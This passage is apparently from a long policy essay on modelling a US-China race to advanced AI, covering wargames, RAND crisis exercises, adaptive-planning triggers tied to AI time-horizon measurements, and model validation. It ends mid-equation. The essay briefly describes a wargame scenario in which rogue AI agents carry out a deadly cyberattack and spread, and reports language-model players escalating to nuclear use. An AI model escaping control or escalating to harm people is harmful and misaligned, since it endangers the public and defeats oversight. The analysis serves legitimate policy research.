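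An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, describes the data from wargames as fundamentally human. Players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that might never come out in an interview. The essay argues that when a game runs only once or twice, the way players reach their decisions is as informative as the decisions themselves.

A two-hour game explores only one future, however, so playing 10,000 futures once each would take more than two years non-stop. A computer can run the RAND race model in all of them almost at once, but the countries in that model can only hold or accelerate.

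### The model-game cycle

An analyst can use the two methods in turn:

1. **Explore with the models.** Run every policy over the ensemble and use scenario discovery to find where each one fails.
2. **Pick a future to play.** If every policy fails there, the game is a search for new levers. If the best policy depends on the rival's reply, it is a search for response rules.
3. **Stage the game.** Turn the numbers into a briefing. Players should get intelligence reports and expert opinions that disagree, as officials would, and not a payoff table.
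4. **Code the moves.** Two analysts separately go through the notes and classify each move as a lever, a response rule, a new unknown or something the models already include.
5. **Rerun the models** with the additions, and look for new failures.

Suppose analysts stage a game at g = 16 and c = 10, where hold fails because a country gains more by accelerating. The team playing China develops AI at the baseline pace but steals American work. The analysts then add theft to the model as a move open to both countries. Let t be the chance theft succeeds, and assume success puts the two countries level, so each wins half the time. A country that accelerates alone then gains (1 − t)g on average instead of g. When both countries hold, they are already level, so theft has no effect.

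| Chance that theft succeeds | US payoff if both hold | US payoff if it accelerates and China holds | Futures in which accelerating alone pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 66 | 24.75% |
| 50% | 60 | 58 | 12.4% |
| 10% | 60 | 64.4 | 22.3% |

If theft has a 50 percent chance of success, it turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, because a country gains less from racing ahead when its rival can copy the results. If the United States then invests in laboratory security, one of the five levers, and cuts China's chance of success to 10 percent, the United States again gains more by accelerating alone than by holding. Mutual holding is no longer an equilibrium, so with these numbers, better American security restarts the race.

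Another round might change that conclusion. In this version of the model, the only effect of theft is to make the race more even. If a discovered theft could also lead to war, security would have the added benefit of reducing that risk, which the model leaves out. The next game could therefore begin with the United States discovering a theft, to see how the American team reacts. The cycle can stop when new games no longer produce moves that change how the policies compare.

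### Automated players in the 1980s

During the Cold War, the Pentagon wanted the realism of human wargames along with the speed and repeatability of computer models. RAND tried to provide both with the RAND Strategy Assessment System, which put automated players inside a wargame. A Blue Agent played the United States, a Red Agent the Soviet Union, and a Green Agent other countries. A military simulation calculated the results of their decisions. Human teams could take over from the Blue and Red Agents.

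The agents followed written rules about when to escalate, hold back or stop fighting. RAND wrote alternative versions of the American and Soviet leaderships, nicknamed Sam and Ivan, with different attitudes to risk and beliefs about the opponent. An analyst could test one American strategy against several Ivans and see whether a threat that deterred one provoked another. The programming language was close enough to English that specialists on the Soviet Union could read the rules and dispute them.

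Each Ivan, a model of a national leader, was in effect a response rule together with the reasons for it. Steven Bankes worked on these models with Paul Davis and James Kahan in the mid-1980s, several years before he published his case for exploratory modeling. But an automated player could do only what its rules allowed, and nobody could test an Ivan against real Soviet decisions in a nuclear war.

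### Intelligence Rising

The fullest published record of games about AI races comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that grew out of role-playing sessions at Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, usually American and Chinese. Each turn represents two years. A team divides up its AI research effort and chooses up to two policy actions, from signing a treaty to hacking a rival. All the teams commit before they see each other's choices, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. Research moves the teams up a technology tree towards "radically transformative AI", which the designers compare in importance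 to farming and the steam engine.

The findings come from the three facilitators' memories. They had filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of that person's own forms. The facilitators separately listed answers to three questions, including which storylines and behaviours recurred, and then sorted the answers into groups together. This is a structured elicitation, but it had no seed questions to test how accurately the facilitators remembered the games.

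Some of the recurring patterns could improve a race model. Others owe a lot to the rules.

| What recurred | What the game itself contributed | How an analyst could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams stole AI model weights or research secrets | Each team has a cyber power score and can act in secret | A new move, theft |
| In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it deploying | Gaining cyber or military power counts towards winning | A response rule: attack when the leader is about to deploy |
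| In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, parties often cheated | The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or defect | A new unknown, the chance of cheating |
| China nationalised its AI companies more easily than the United States did | American attempts have to pass extra checks | An assumption to vary |

The last pattern is weak evidence about either country, since the facilitators made nationalisation harder for the American team. The designers also set up the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early, and in most games they did. The runner-up's attack is more informative. It resembles the preemptive strikes in Root's games, but here players chose it themselves from an open set of actions.

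Most strikingly, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew about the risks. Some players did pause development before anyone reached that level, and this often prevented a catastrophe. This difference suggests modeling the race with two decision points, one early and one just before deployment. The one-shot RAND model has a single choice, so it cannot represent a country that would accept a pause in the second year but refuse one in the eighth.

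### Crisis exercises at RAND

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are shorter and focus on one government. Ten to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, usually playing members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction. By October 2025, when RAND published its first report on the exercises, it had run 52 of them using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

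The first report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario begins with intelligence that China has launched a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Those who emphasised safety would give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. In the terms of the RAND race model, the first group believes that g is greater than c, and the second believes the opposite. The players arrived independently at the comparison on which the model depends, which is some evidence that the comparison is useful.

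The players also wanted to know whether the technical claims were true, how much time they had to act, and how long an advantage from AGI would last, all of which the model leaves out. The model assumes that both countries know the payoffs, but these players were unsure whether AGI had arrived. A study could include that doubt by giving the United States a noisy signal of China's progress instead of the true value.

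Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers Robot Insurgency, a scenario that shows how a misreading could turn a crisis into a war. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

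In all four runs, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Because they could hardly do both, they also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These are robust policies in the RDM sense, and the players found them through discussion.

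Misattribution can go straight into the matching rule, the American promise to copy China's choice. Let m be the chance that Washington wrongly concludes that China is accelerating, and accelerates before China can react. Each false alarm costs a China that is holding g + c. As before, u is the chance that a real Chinese acceleration goes unanswered. China should hold if:

ug + m(g + c) < c

When g = 16, c = 10 and every real acceleration is answered, the rule works only if m is below 38 percent. If half of all accelerations go unanswered, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent lowers the share of futures in which China keeps holding from about 88 percent to 83.5 percent. Better attribution would therefore strengthen an agreement as well as help during a crisis.

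Nobody plays China in either of these RAND scenarios, and the designers decide in advance what it does. The exercises can therefore suggest American levers and priorities for intelligence gathering, but they cannot produce rules for how China would respond. Producing those rules requires a game with an opposing player. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published in 2026 by RAND's Abby Doll and colleagues, gives an overview of one such game, the two-player Breakwater, and some initial observations. Two-player games are relatively easy to repeat and to compare with two-country race models. However, because each side has only one player, nobody has to win over colleagues, whereas disagreements among officials shaped much of the advice in Two Moonshots.

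### Weak points in the evidence

The number of runs is small. Even if the runs were independent, at the 95 percent confidence level something seen in four runs out of four could have a true rate as low as 47 percent, and a choice that never came up in 43 games could have a rate of almost 7 percent.

The runs were not independent trials. The three Intelligence Rising facilitators helped design the game, ran it, compared notes between games, recalled what happened and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that these overlapping roles could push the stories in particular directions. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. These changes were sensible in an exercise meant to produce ideas, but they make differences between the runs harder to interpret.

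None of this work included a control, meaning a matching set of games with one feature changed. Without one, researchers can't tell whether runners-up attacked because they were losing or because the rules rewarded military power. A modest test would be to play the same scenario ten times with that reward and ten times without it, using similar players.

The players were also unlike the people who would make these decisions. All five conference games of Intelligence Rising took place at meetings of the Effective Altruism community, which is unusually concerned about AI risk, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. In Robot Insurgency, analysts from RAND and elsewhere took 33 of the 50 places. Current or former senior government officials took seven, and one of the four runs had no such officials.

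For a study of competition with China, the shortage of Chinese players is more serious. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that their players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were more comfortable playing Western roles. They also found that teams playing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. This result shows how Western players imagine Beijing, so it would be a mistake to model it as Chinese behaviour. Specialists on Chinese politics could at least criticise the portrayal after each game, as Soviet specialists could criticise an Ivan.

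Both Intelligence Rising and Two Moonshots also assume a race from the start. Intelligence Rising is explicitly about race-like conditions, and Two Moonshots opens with a Chinese crash programme. Players' decisions to race in these games are therefore not evidence that China is racing now. A balanced study would also include games in which China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy and American teams receive ambiguous intelligence reports. If those teams still accelerate, analysts would learn something about how Washington might start a race by mistake.

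### Language models as players

Language models could make games much easier to repeat. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, estimate that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players would take months to complete dozens. An analyst can also specify an AI player's background and information exactly, and change one detail at a time. But a thousand games with the same model only measure that model more precisely. They don't remove any bias it has, just as weighing something repeatedly on a faulty scale doesn't correct the error.

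The best-known suspected bias is towards escalation. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cite research by Kenneth Payne in which AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. But in their own game, a border crisis between two nuclear powers, the players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side's instructions were instead to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

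Unlike the players in Payne's game, League and Dawson's players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and had no assigned goal in the first two cases.

| | Players write their own moves | Players choose from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | No war, in two cases | Neither study tested this |
| The game assigns a goal | Nuclear use, in one case | Nuclear use in 95 percent of Payne's simulations |

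The left-hand column suggests that the assigned goal caused the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer another explanation, that the models learned from texts with a lot about coercion and deterrence and little about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each case only a few times and say they cannot separate the explanations. They propose filling in all four cells with a few hundred runs of a single fixed model version. The result matters for research on AI races, because telling an AI player to "win the race" also assigns it a goal.

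AI players can also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation. A model trained on a great deal of writing about the nuclear arms race might replay that race in a game about AI. League and Dawson also cite research showing that models prompted in the language of a country that tightly controls its press give answers more favorable to that country's government, so a model playing China might behave differently in Mandarin and in English.

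For now, AI players are most useful for suggesting moves. An analyst could run a thousand games using AI models from several companies, collect every distinct move and ask human experts which ones belong in the race models. The analyst should ignore how often each move appeared, because that may depend on the AI model, the prompt or the menu.

### What a game can establish

When players make a move, they show that informed people can think of it and consider it acceptable in their role. That is enough reason to add the move to the ensemble. It isn't evidence that the move would work, because in Intelligence Rising a facilitator's judgement or a roll of the dice decides whether a theft of model weights succeeds. Evidence about feasibility has to come from elsewhere, such as security specialists who know how well laboratories protect their weights.

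A move can also be likely even if no player makes it. Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to take control of the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that this may be a failure of imagination, since the East India Company once held comparable power. An analyst who modeled only what players did would omit this possibility.

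How often a move occurs in games is a poor estimate of how often it would occur in a real race. Although theft was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising, it is better to vary t from 0 to 100 percent and report where the advice changes than to set it close to 100 percent. At g = 16 and c = 10, the advice changes at t = 37.5 percent. Above that, a country gains nothing by accelerating alone. Security specialists can discuss which side of that figure American laboratories are on without knowing how the games turned out.

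## Planning to change course: signposts and triggers

The best US policy in the running example depends on things nobody knows yet, such as whether c exceeds g and whether China would hold in reply. Some of these will become clearer with time, so an adaptive plan starts with a policy that is acceptable now and prepares changes to it. The government watches a few signposts, which are observable quantities that show which kind of future is developing. It also sets triggers in advance, which are the signpost values at which a prepared change begins.

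### Mapping the switches

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to draw up such plans and illustrates it with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners work out the tipping point of each possible action, meaning the conditions under which it would stop meeting their goals. For example, a reservoir might be big enough until summer river flow falls by a fifth. That could happen in 2035 if the climate dries quickly and in 2080 if it doesn't, so planners can agree on the tipping point even if they disagree about how quickly the climate will dry.

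They then draw a diagram that looks like a metro map. Each line is an action that ends at its tipping point, and the stations are places to change to another line. A route across the map is a pathway. Planners compare pathways by cost and side effects, and check which first steps leave the most routes open. Some steps close off later ones. For example, once a town builds houses on a floodplain, giving that land back to the river becomes expensive.

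In the running example, mutual holding reaches its tipping point when g rises above c.

### Finding the weak assumptions

An older method starts from an existing plan. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) developed it at RAND for the US Army and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (plausible events could make them fail during the plan's lifetime). For each one they choose a signpost, as well as a shaping action to make the assumption more likely to stay true and a hedging action to prepare for its failure.

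Suppose the United States starts with chip controls and investment in security. One load-bearing assumption is that the controls keep China behind. This assumption is vulnerable because smugglers can get chips into China and Chinese companies can learn to make better ones. The signpost is Chinese computing capacity. Persuading allies to restrict chipmaking equipment would be a shaping action, and strengthening defences against AI-enabled attacks would be a hedge.

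The method finds assumptions that a computer search cannot, because the search varies only what the analyst put in the model. But the method does not help analysts choose between pathways, so the two methods work best together.

### A small map for US policy

The United States could switch from chip controls and security investment to a verified pause, acceleration or resilience. Resilience here means accepting that China will have similar AI and focusing on withstanding attacks and accidents. When to switch is a separate question from how well each policy performs.

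| Switch to | When the starting policy stops being enough | Main signposts | What the switch closes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified pause | The shared danger outweighs the gain from racing, and China would stop too | Time horizons, share of AI research done by AI | Little, if the US can resume development |
| Acceleration | China starts a crash programme, and the added danger is low enough to accept | Signs of a crash programme | Probably a later pause |
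| Resilience | China catches up despite the controls | Chinese computing capacity | Little, apart from the money spent |

Switching to acceleration is the hardest change to undo, because once both countries have moved their best work to secret sites, neither can easily show the other that it has stopped.

The starting policy might also rule out a later pause. Strict controls give Chinese companies more reason to make their own chips, and inspectors could not use American sales records to find those chips. Neglect can also rule out a pause, because a pause needs inspectors, equipment and agreed rules, which take time to prepare.

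### Current readings

The best-known signpost is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluator METR, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The latest figures, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, 2026), show horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

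The public has only partial measures of how much AI research is done by AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners should rethink their assumptions when AI has substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research. The 46 percent figure is not directly comparable to that trigger because it measures success on one class of task, not the share of all research that AI has automated.

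Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) reports that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That suggests China could not quickly match the biggest American training runs at one site. But the comparison doesn't show China's total capacity, which matters more if Chinese laboratories can spread a training run over several sites.

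No one publishes a regular measure of whether China is running a crash AI programme. Analysts could watch for leading researchers who stop publishing or travelling, the state taking chips from commercial companies, and new power lines to guarded sites. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so several together would be stronger evidence than any one alone.

### When the response has to start

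A government that needs a year to prepare has to start a year before the danger arrives. If a signpost doubles every d months and the response takes L months, then:

trigger = danger point / 2^(L/d)

Suppose the danger point is a 160-hour horizon, about a month of full-time work, and a verified pause takes 12 months to prepare. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold during the preparation, so the trigger belongs at about 16 hours. With the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, the trigger would belong at about 49 hours.

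| Doubling time | Trigger for a 12-month response | Time from 27 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 16 hours | 9 months |
| 4.7 months | 27 hours | 12 months |
| 7 months | 49 hours | 18 months |

At the faster rate, AI passed the trigger in about late August 2026. If the government started preparing in December, it would be ready in December 2027, more than three months after the trend reaches 160 hours. The middle row shows how much this conclusion depends on the trend. If horizons double more slowly than every 4.7 months, AI has not yet reached the trigger.

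The government has more control over L than over d. If it could prepare in six months instead of 12, the trigger would move to about 50 hours, and it would have about three months left before it had to start. Cutting those six months would help as much as a return to the seven-month trend.

The 160 hours is an assumption for this example. Nobody has shown that danger begins there, although it is roughly as long as the "multiweek" software projects that RAND's review lists as another possible trigger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use a different milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The most bullish of them had previously given it only a 50 percent chance before 2029.

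If AI is speeding up AI research, the doubling time could shrink further. With a doubling time of 2.4 months, the trigger for a 12-month response would be a time horizon of 5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about that figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest measured horizon in January 2026.

### How precise is the reading?

Cotra also reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An official relying on that estimate could not have known whether AI had passed a 16-hour trigger, or even a 49-hour one.

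The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put the 12-month trigger between about 12 and 20 hours. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, so AI could have passed the 16-hour trigger seven months ago or still be more than a month away from it.

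Smaller technical choices matter less. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. At the current pace, a 20 percent reduction is equivalent to a delay of five weeks.

Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Planners should leave that easy stretch out of any trend they extend to 160 hours. The 3.6-month rate is less exposed to this problem than the seven-month one, because the best models already had time horizons near an hour in March 2025.

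### False alarms and missed alarms

If a trigger is too sensitive, a government changes course unnecessarily, and if it is not sensitive enough, the government responds too late. Where to set it depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Take the switch to acceleration, and assume again that China always answers acceleration with acceleration. Missing a Chinese acceleration then costs the United States g and a false alarm costs it c, so switching is better when the probability that China is accelerating exceeds:

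c/(g + c)

At g = 16, that is 38 percent when c = 10 and 56 percent when c = 20.

Suppose officials start with a 20 percent probability of a Chinese crash programme. A signpost detects 80 percent of real programmes but also gives an alarm 20 percent of the time when there is no programme. After an alarm, the probability rises to 50 percent. On that evidence, the United States should accelerate if c, the harm from acting on a false alarm, is 10 but not if it is 20.

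Preparation can start much earlier than action. If securing power and building sites means giving up 2 points, and the United States could not respond in time to save the 16 points without them, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 12.5 percent. The officials' starting estimate of 20 percent already exceeds that. A plan should therefore have one trigger for preparing and a higher one for switching.

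RAND's review warns against assuming that preparation has no downsides. It notes that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, while the losses from too much caution, such as research that nobody pursued, are hard to see. Strict new rules for every AI developer should therefore need stronger evidence than an inspection corps, which offers protection with few downsides.

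### When signposts disagree

The laboratories give conflicting accounts of how much AI is speeding up their research.

- **Anthropic:** METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, gives METR's range as a speed-up of 30 percent to a tripling.
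- **OpenAI:** OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a broad internal impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warns that the overall pace probably won't keep up with its measures of coding and experiments.
- **Google DeepMind:** the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later its chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported.

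These accounts could all be true, because the laboratories may be at different stages, and some measure work done while others measure progress. RAND's review notes that more automation might be needed just to keep progress at its present rate. For a danger that any one laboratory could cause, planners should look at the highest credible reading rather than the average.

The gap between tests and real work is harder to resolve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives those internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon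 is growing much more slowly than that rate.

OpenAI's 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours supports the same conclusion, because it implies a 50 percent horizon of about three hours for that kind of work, well below the 16-hour trigger. So whether AI has passed the trigger depends on whether the danger comes from work with checkable answers or from messy research that needs judgement. Faisal reports that in one of METR's new tests, models had to design evaluations that METR could use, and none was good enough. That is some reason to think fully automated research is further away than the 27-hour figure suggests, though it is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which publishes much less internal data.

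Officials could handle disagreement by requiring more than one alarm before they act. If they watch three independent signposts, each as accurate as the one above, and act only when at least two give an alarm, the probability that a crash programme is under way when they act is 68 percent instead of 50. That would justify accelerating even at c = 20.

But signposts are often not independent. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI capability but not on a fourth. The three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where laboratories can check answers automatically and train models on the tasks. Counting them as three separate alarms would exaggerate the evidence. If three signposts always moved together, the probability after an alarm would still be 50 percent.

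### Secrecy and deception

The 27-hour figure describes public models, and laboratories have stronger ones. Kahn reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the best internal model is three months ahead, its horizon is about 48 hours, and it will reach 160 hours in six months rather than nine.

METR got unusual access to Anthropic, but the public did not see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. METR also could not examine how Anthropic divides its computing between improving capabilities and improving safety, according to Kahn. Access would not remove all doubt, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government could require laboratories to report such measures confidentially in a standard form, which RAND's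 review recommends they start developing now.

Washington has no similar way to see inside Chinese laboratories, and China has a reason to hide an acceleration. Suppose it conceals its work well enough that the signpost detects only 40 percent of crash programmes instead of 80. If there is no alarm, the probability that a programme is under way is then 16 percent, not 6 percent. Preparation is worthwhile above 12.5 percent, so officials who still believed the signpost detected 80 percent of programmes would stop preparing too soon.

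China could also stay just below a published trigger, for instance by splitting a large computing site into several smaller ones. Planners can publish the signposts but keep the exact triggers secret, and give more weight to signposts that are hard to hide, such as electricity use. American companies can also mislead planners, since a company that wants subsidies or looser rules gains if officials believe a Chinese crash programme has begun.

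A verified pause needs a signpost that both countries trust. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to coordinate a slowdown among laboratories. Developers calculate perplexity on their own computers, so rival states would still need inspectors to confirm which model the developers tested.

### Making sure someone acts

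A government can fail to act even when a trigger is reached. RAND's review advises against automatic "trip wires", partly because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any single one dramatically changing policy. It argues that officials cannot specify thresholds well in advance, will dispute what they mean when AI reaches them, and may need a response that nobody foresaw. It recommends using indicators to structure regular assessment instead.

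That is a good argument against automatically starting a pause or an acceleration, but a weaker one against automatically starting preparations. At the current pace, officials who wait for agreement on what a 16-hour horizon means would see the horizon double in less than four months. A reasonable compromise is to let a trigger release money and staff that Congress has already approved, and require senior officials to meet within about two weeks. They would still decide whether to switch, but preparations would go ahead unless they decided to stop them.

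Reviews also have to be frequent enough to keep up with AI progress. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold between annual reviews but only 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. At each review, officials should update the doubling time and the preparation time, and record why they moved any trigger. Without that record, they could keep raising a trigger whenever it became inconvenient.

What a trigger measures can change even if its threshold stays fixed. METR's latest results use new, harder tasks, and the human completion times for most of them are estimated rather than measured, so 16 hours on the new tests may not represent the same ability as 16 hours on the old ones. A law that uses a time horizon as a trigger should therefore also specify which tests count and who may replace them.

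## Testing race models without a past AI race

Signposts such as METR's time horizons show how fast AI is improving, not whether a race model is right. The usual way to test a model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but no race to AGI has finished.

Even a finished race would reveal little about x, the cautious country's chance of winning in the RAND race model when it holds and the other country accelerates. If the accelerating country won, that result would fit very different values of x fairly well, since it has a probability of 90 percent if x is 0.1 and 60 percent if x is 0.4. At c = 10, the difference between x = 0.3 and x = 0.4 changes which game the countries are playing. Telling those two values apart would take about 140 finished races, even if analysts accepted a 5 percent chance of a false positive and a 20 percent chance of missing the difference. If both countries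 accelerated, the result would give no information about x, because each would win half the time regardless of its value.

Modellers can still run two checks that Bankes mentions: testing parts of a model separately, and seeing whether the whole model reproduces general features of the system's behaviour. These checks reduce uncertainty, but not enough to support detailed predictions. Bankes also points out that people use "valid" both as a yes-or-no verdict and as a matter of degree. Partial checks can increase a race model's degree of validity but can never justify a verdict that it is valid.

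### Six uses for a bad model

Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, asked what analysts at RAND could legitimately do with models that had failed a test or could not be tested. His "bad" models include those that data neither support nor contradict, and most race models are of this kind. He listed six uses, each with its own standard. The last column applies them to AI competition.

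| Use | How to judge the model | Possible use in a race study |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Check that it summarises data correctly, or that people collect better data because of it | Giving agencies a reason to count chips every quarter |
| Part of an automatic system | Measure how well the whole system works, without relying on the model | Combining several signposts into one alarm |
| An *a fortiori* argument | Check that its assumptions are a genuine bound on reality | Showing that holding is better even when the inputs favour accelerating |
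| An aid to thinking | Compare the good ideas it prompts with its cost, and test them elsewhere | Noticing that a lead may make the laggard race |
| Help in selling an idea | Check that it conveys the idea, and state its limits | Explaining a prisoner's dilemma to officials |
| Training | See whether trainees learn the intended behaviour | Practising against an unrealistically skilled rival |

An *a fortiori* argument shows that a policy is better even under conditions unfavourable to it, and therefore better under the real ones. Suppose analysts want to defend holding when China best-responds. They set x to 0.1 and A − B to 100, the values in the running ensemble that most favour accelerating, so g is 40. If c is 45, holding is still better, and it would also be better for any higher x or smaller prize gap.

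The arithmetic is easy, but analysts also need evidence from outside the model that x is at least 0.1 and the gap is at most 100. They must then show that any differences between reality and these assumptions favour holding. Hodges allows them to use the model to show this if its only fault is that some input values are unknown. If it also omits something important, such as sabotage, they need an argument that doesn't depend on the model.

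He was especially critical of models that supposedly provide insight. He imagined leaving blanks on some briefing charts, hiring his 15-year-old nephew to fill in the numbers, and keeping the charts that researchers could plausibly explain. The researchers would be in the same logical position as if the numbers had come from a combat model. A race modeler who gets a surprising result and then thinks of a reason for it is in that position too, until someone finds evidence about real governments or laboratories.

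A model can also prove faulty without any data, if it contradicts the beliefs that went into it. Hodges cited research on simple combat models in which one side withdraws when the odds against it pass a threshold. Each assumption could be reasonable, yet tiny changes in some inputs had extreme effects. The moratorium game has a milder fault of the same kind, because it uses a single input for both risk and speed. Specialists can catch such faults only in models they can follow, so Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, want uncertain models to be comprehensible and explainable to experts on the subject.

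### Validating the research strategy

Exploratory modeling uses many models, none of which has to be correct. *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994), a RAND paper, argues that researchers should therefore validate their research strategy instead of their models. They need to defend their choice of which set of models to consider, how they sample from that set, and the logic that connects the results to their conclusions.

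Outsiders can test an ensemble by trying to describe a plausible race that it leaves out. They would soon succeed with the ensemble in the running example, which cannot represent the worst catastrophes.

To test the sampling, a colleague could secretly change the model so that a policy fails in one small region, then see whether the team finds it. If the region fills 0.5 percent of the ensemble, a random sample of 100 futures would miss it 61 percent of the time, and a sample of 500 would miss it 8 percent. Finding one failure would also not be enough to describe the region.

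The reasoning that leads from the model runs to a recommendation is harder to test. One option is to give a second team the same results, with letters in place of the policies' names, and ask for its recommendation. If the teams disagree, the recommendation depends on something other than the model runs, perhaps a view about how much risk is acceptable. The first team should then state that view openly.

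The models are still open to criticism. *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models* argues that most classic tests do not go far enough for simulations that have not been closely fitted to data.

### What earlier races can teach

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews research on patent races, which economists have studied since the 1970s. Competition can speed up innovation and push firms to move early, but in some conditions it weakens the incentive to innovate. In experiments with contests, people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. That supports the common assumption in race models that a larger gap between the winner's and losers' prizes makes competitors less careful. But a failed research project usually hurts the firm that ran it, so patent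 races offer little evidence about a shared catastrophe.

Nuclear programmes are a closer analogy because governments run them, the work is secret and the danger extends to everyone. They also show that a country can misjudge its rival. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly out of fear of a German bomb, which Germany never came close to building. Nuclear history can suggest response rules and ways to verify an agreement, but it is a poor source of values for A, B or x because few countries have built nuclear weapons and the weapons have no commercial market comparable to AI's.

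Arms races seem easier to test because governments publish military budgets every year. Lewis Richardson described them with a pair of equations. If M and N are two countries' levels of arms, a symmetric version is:

Change in M = kN − aM + h

Change in N = kM − aN + h

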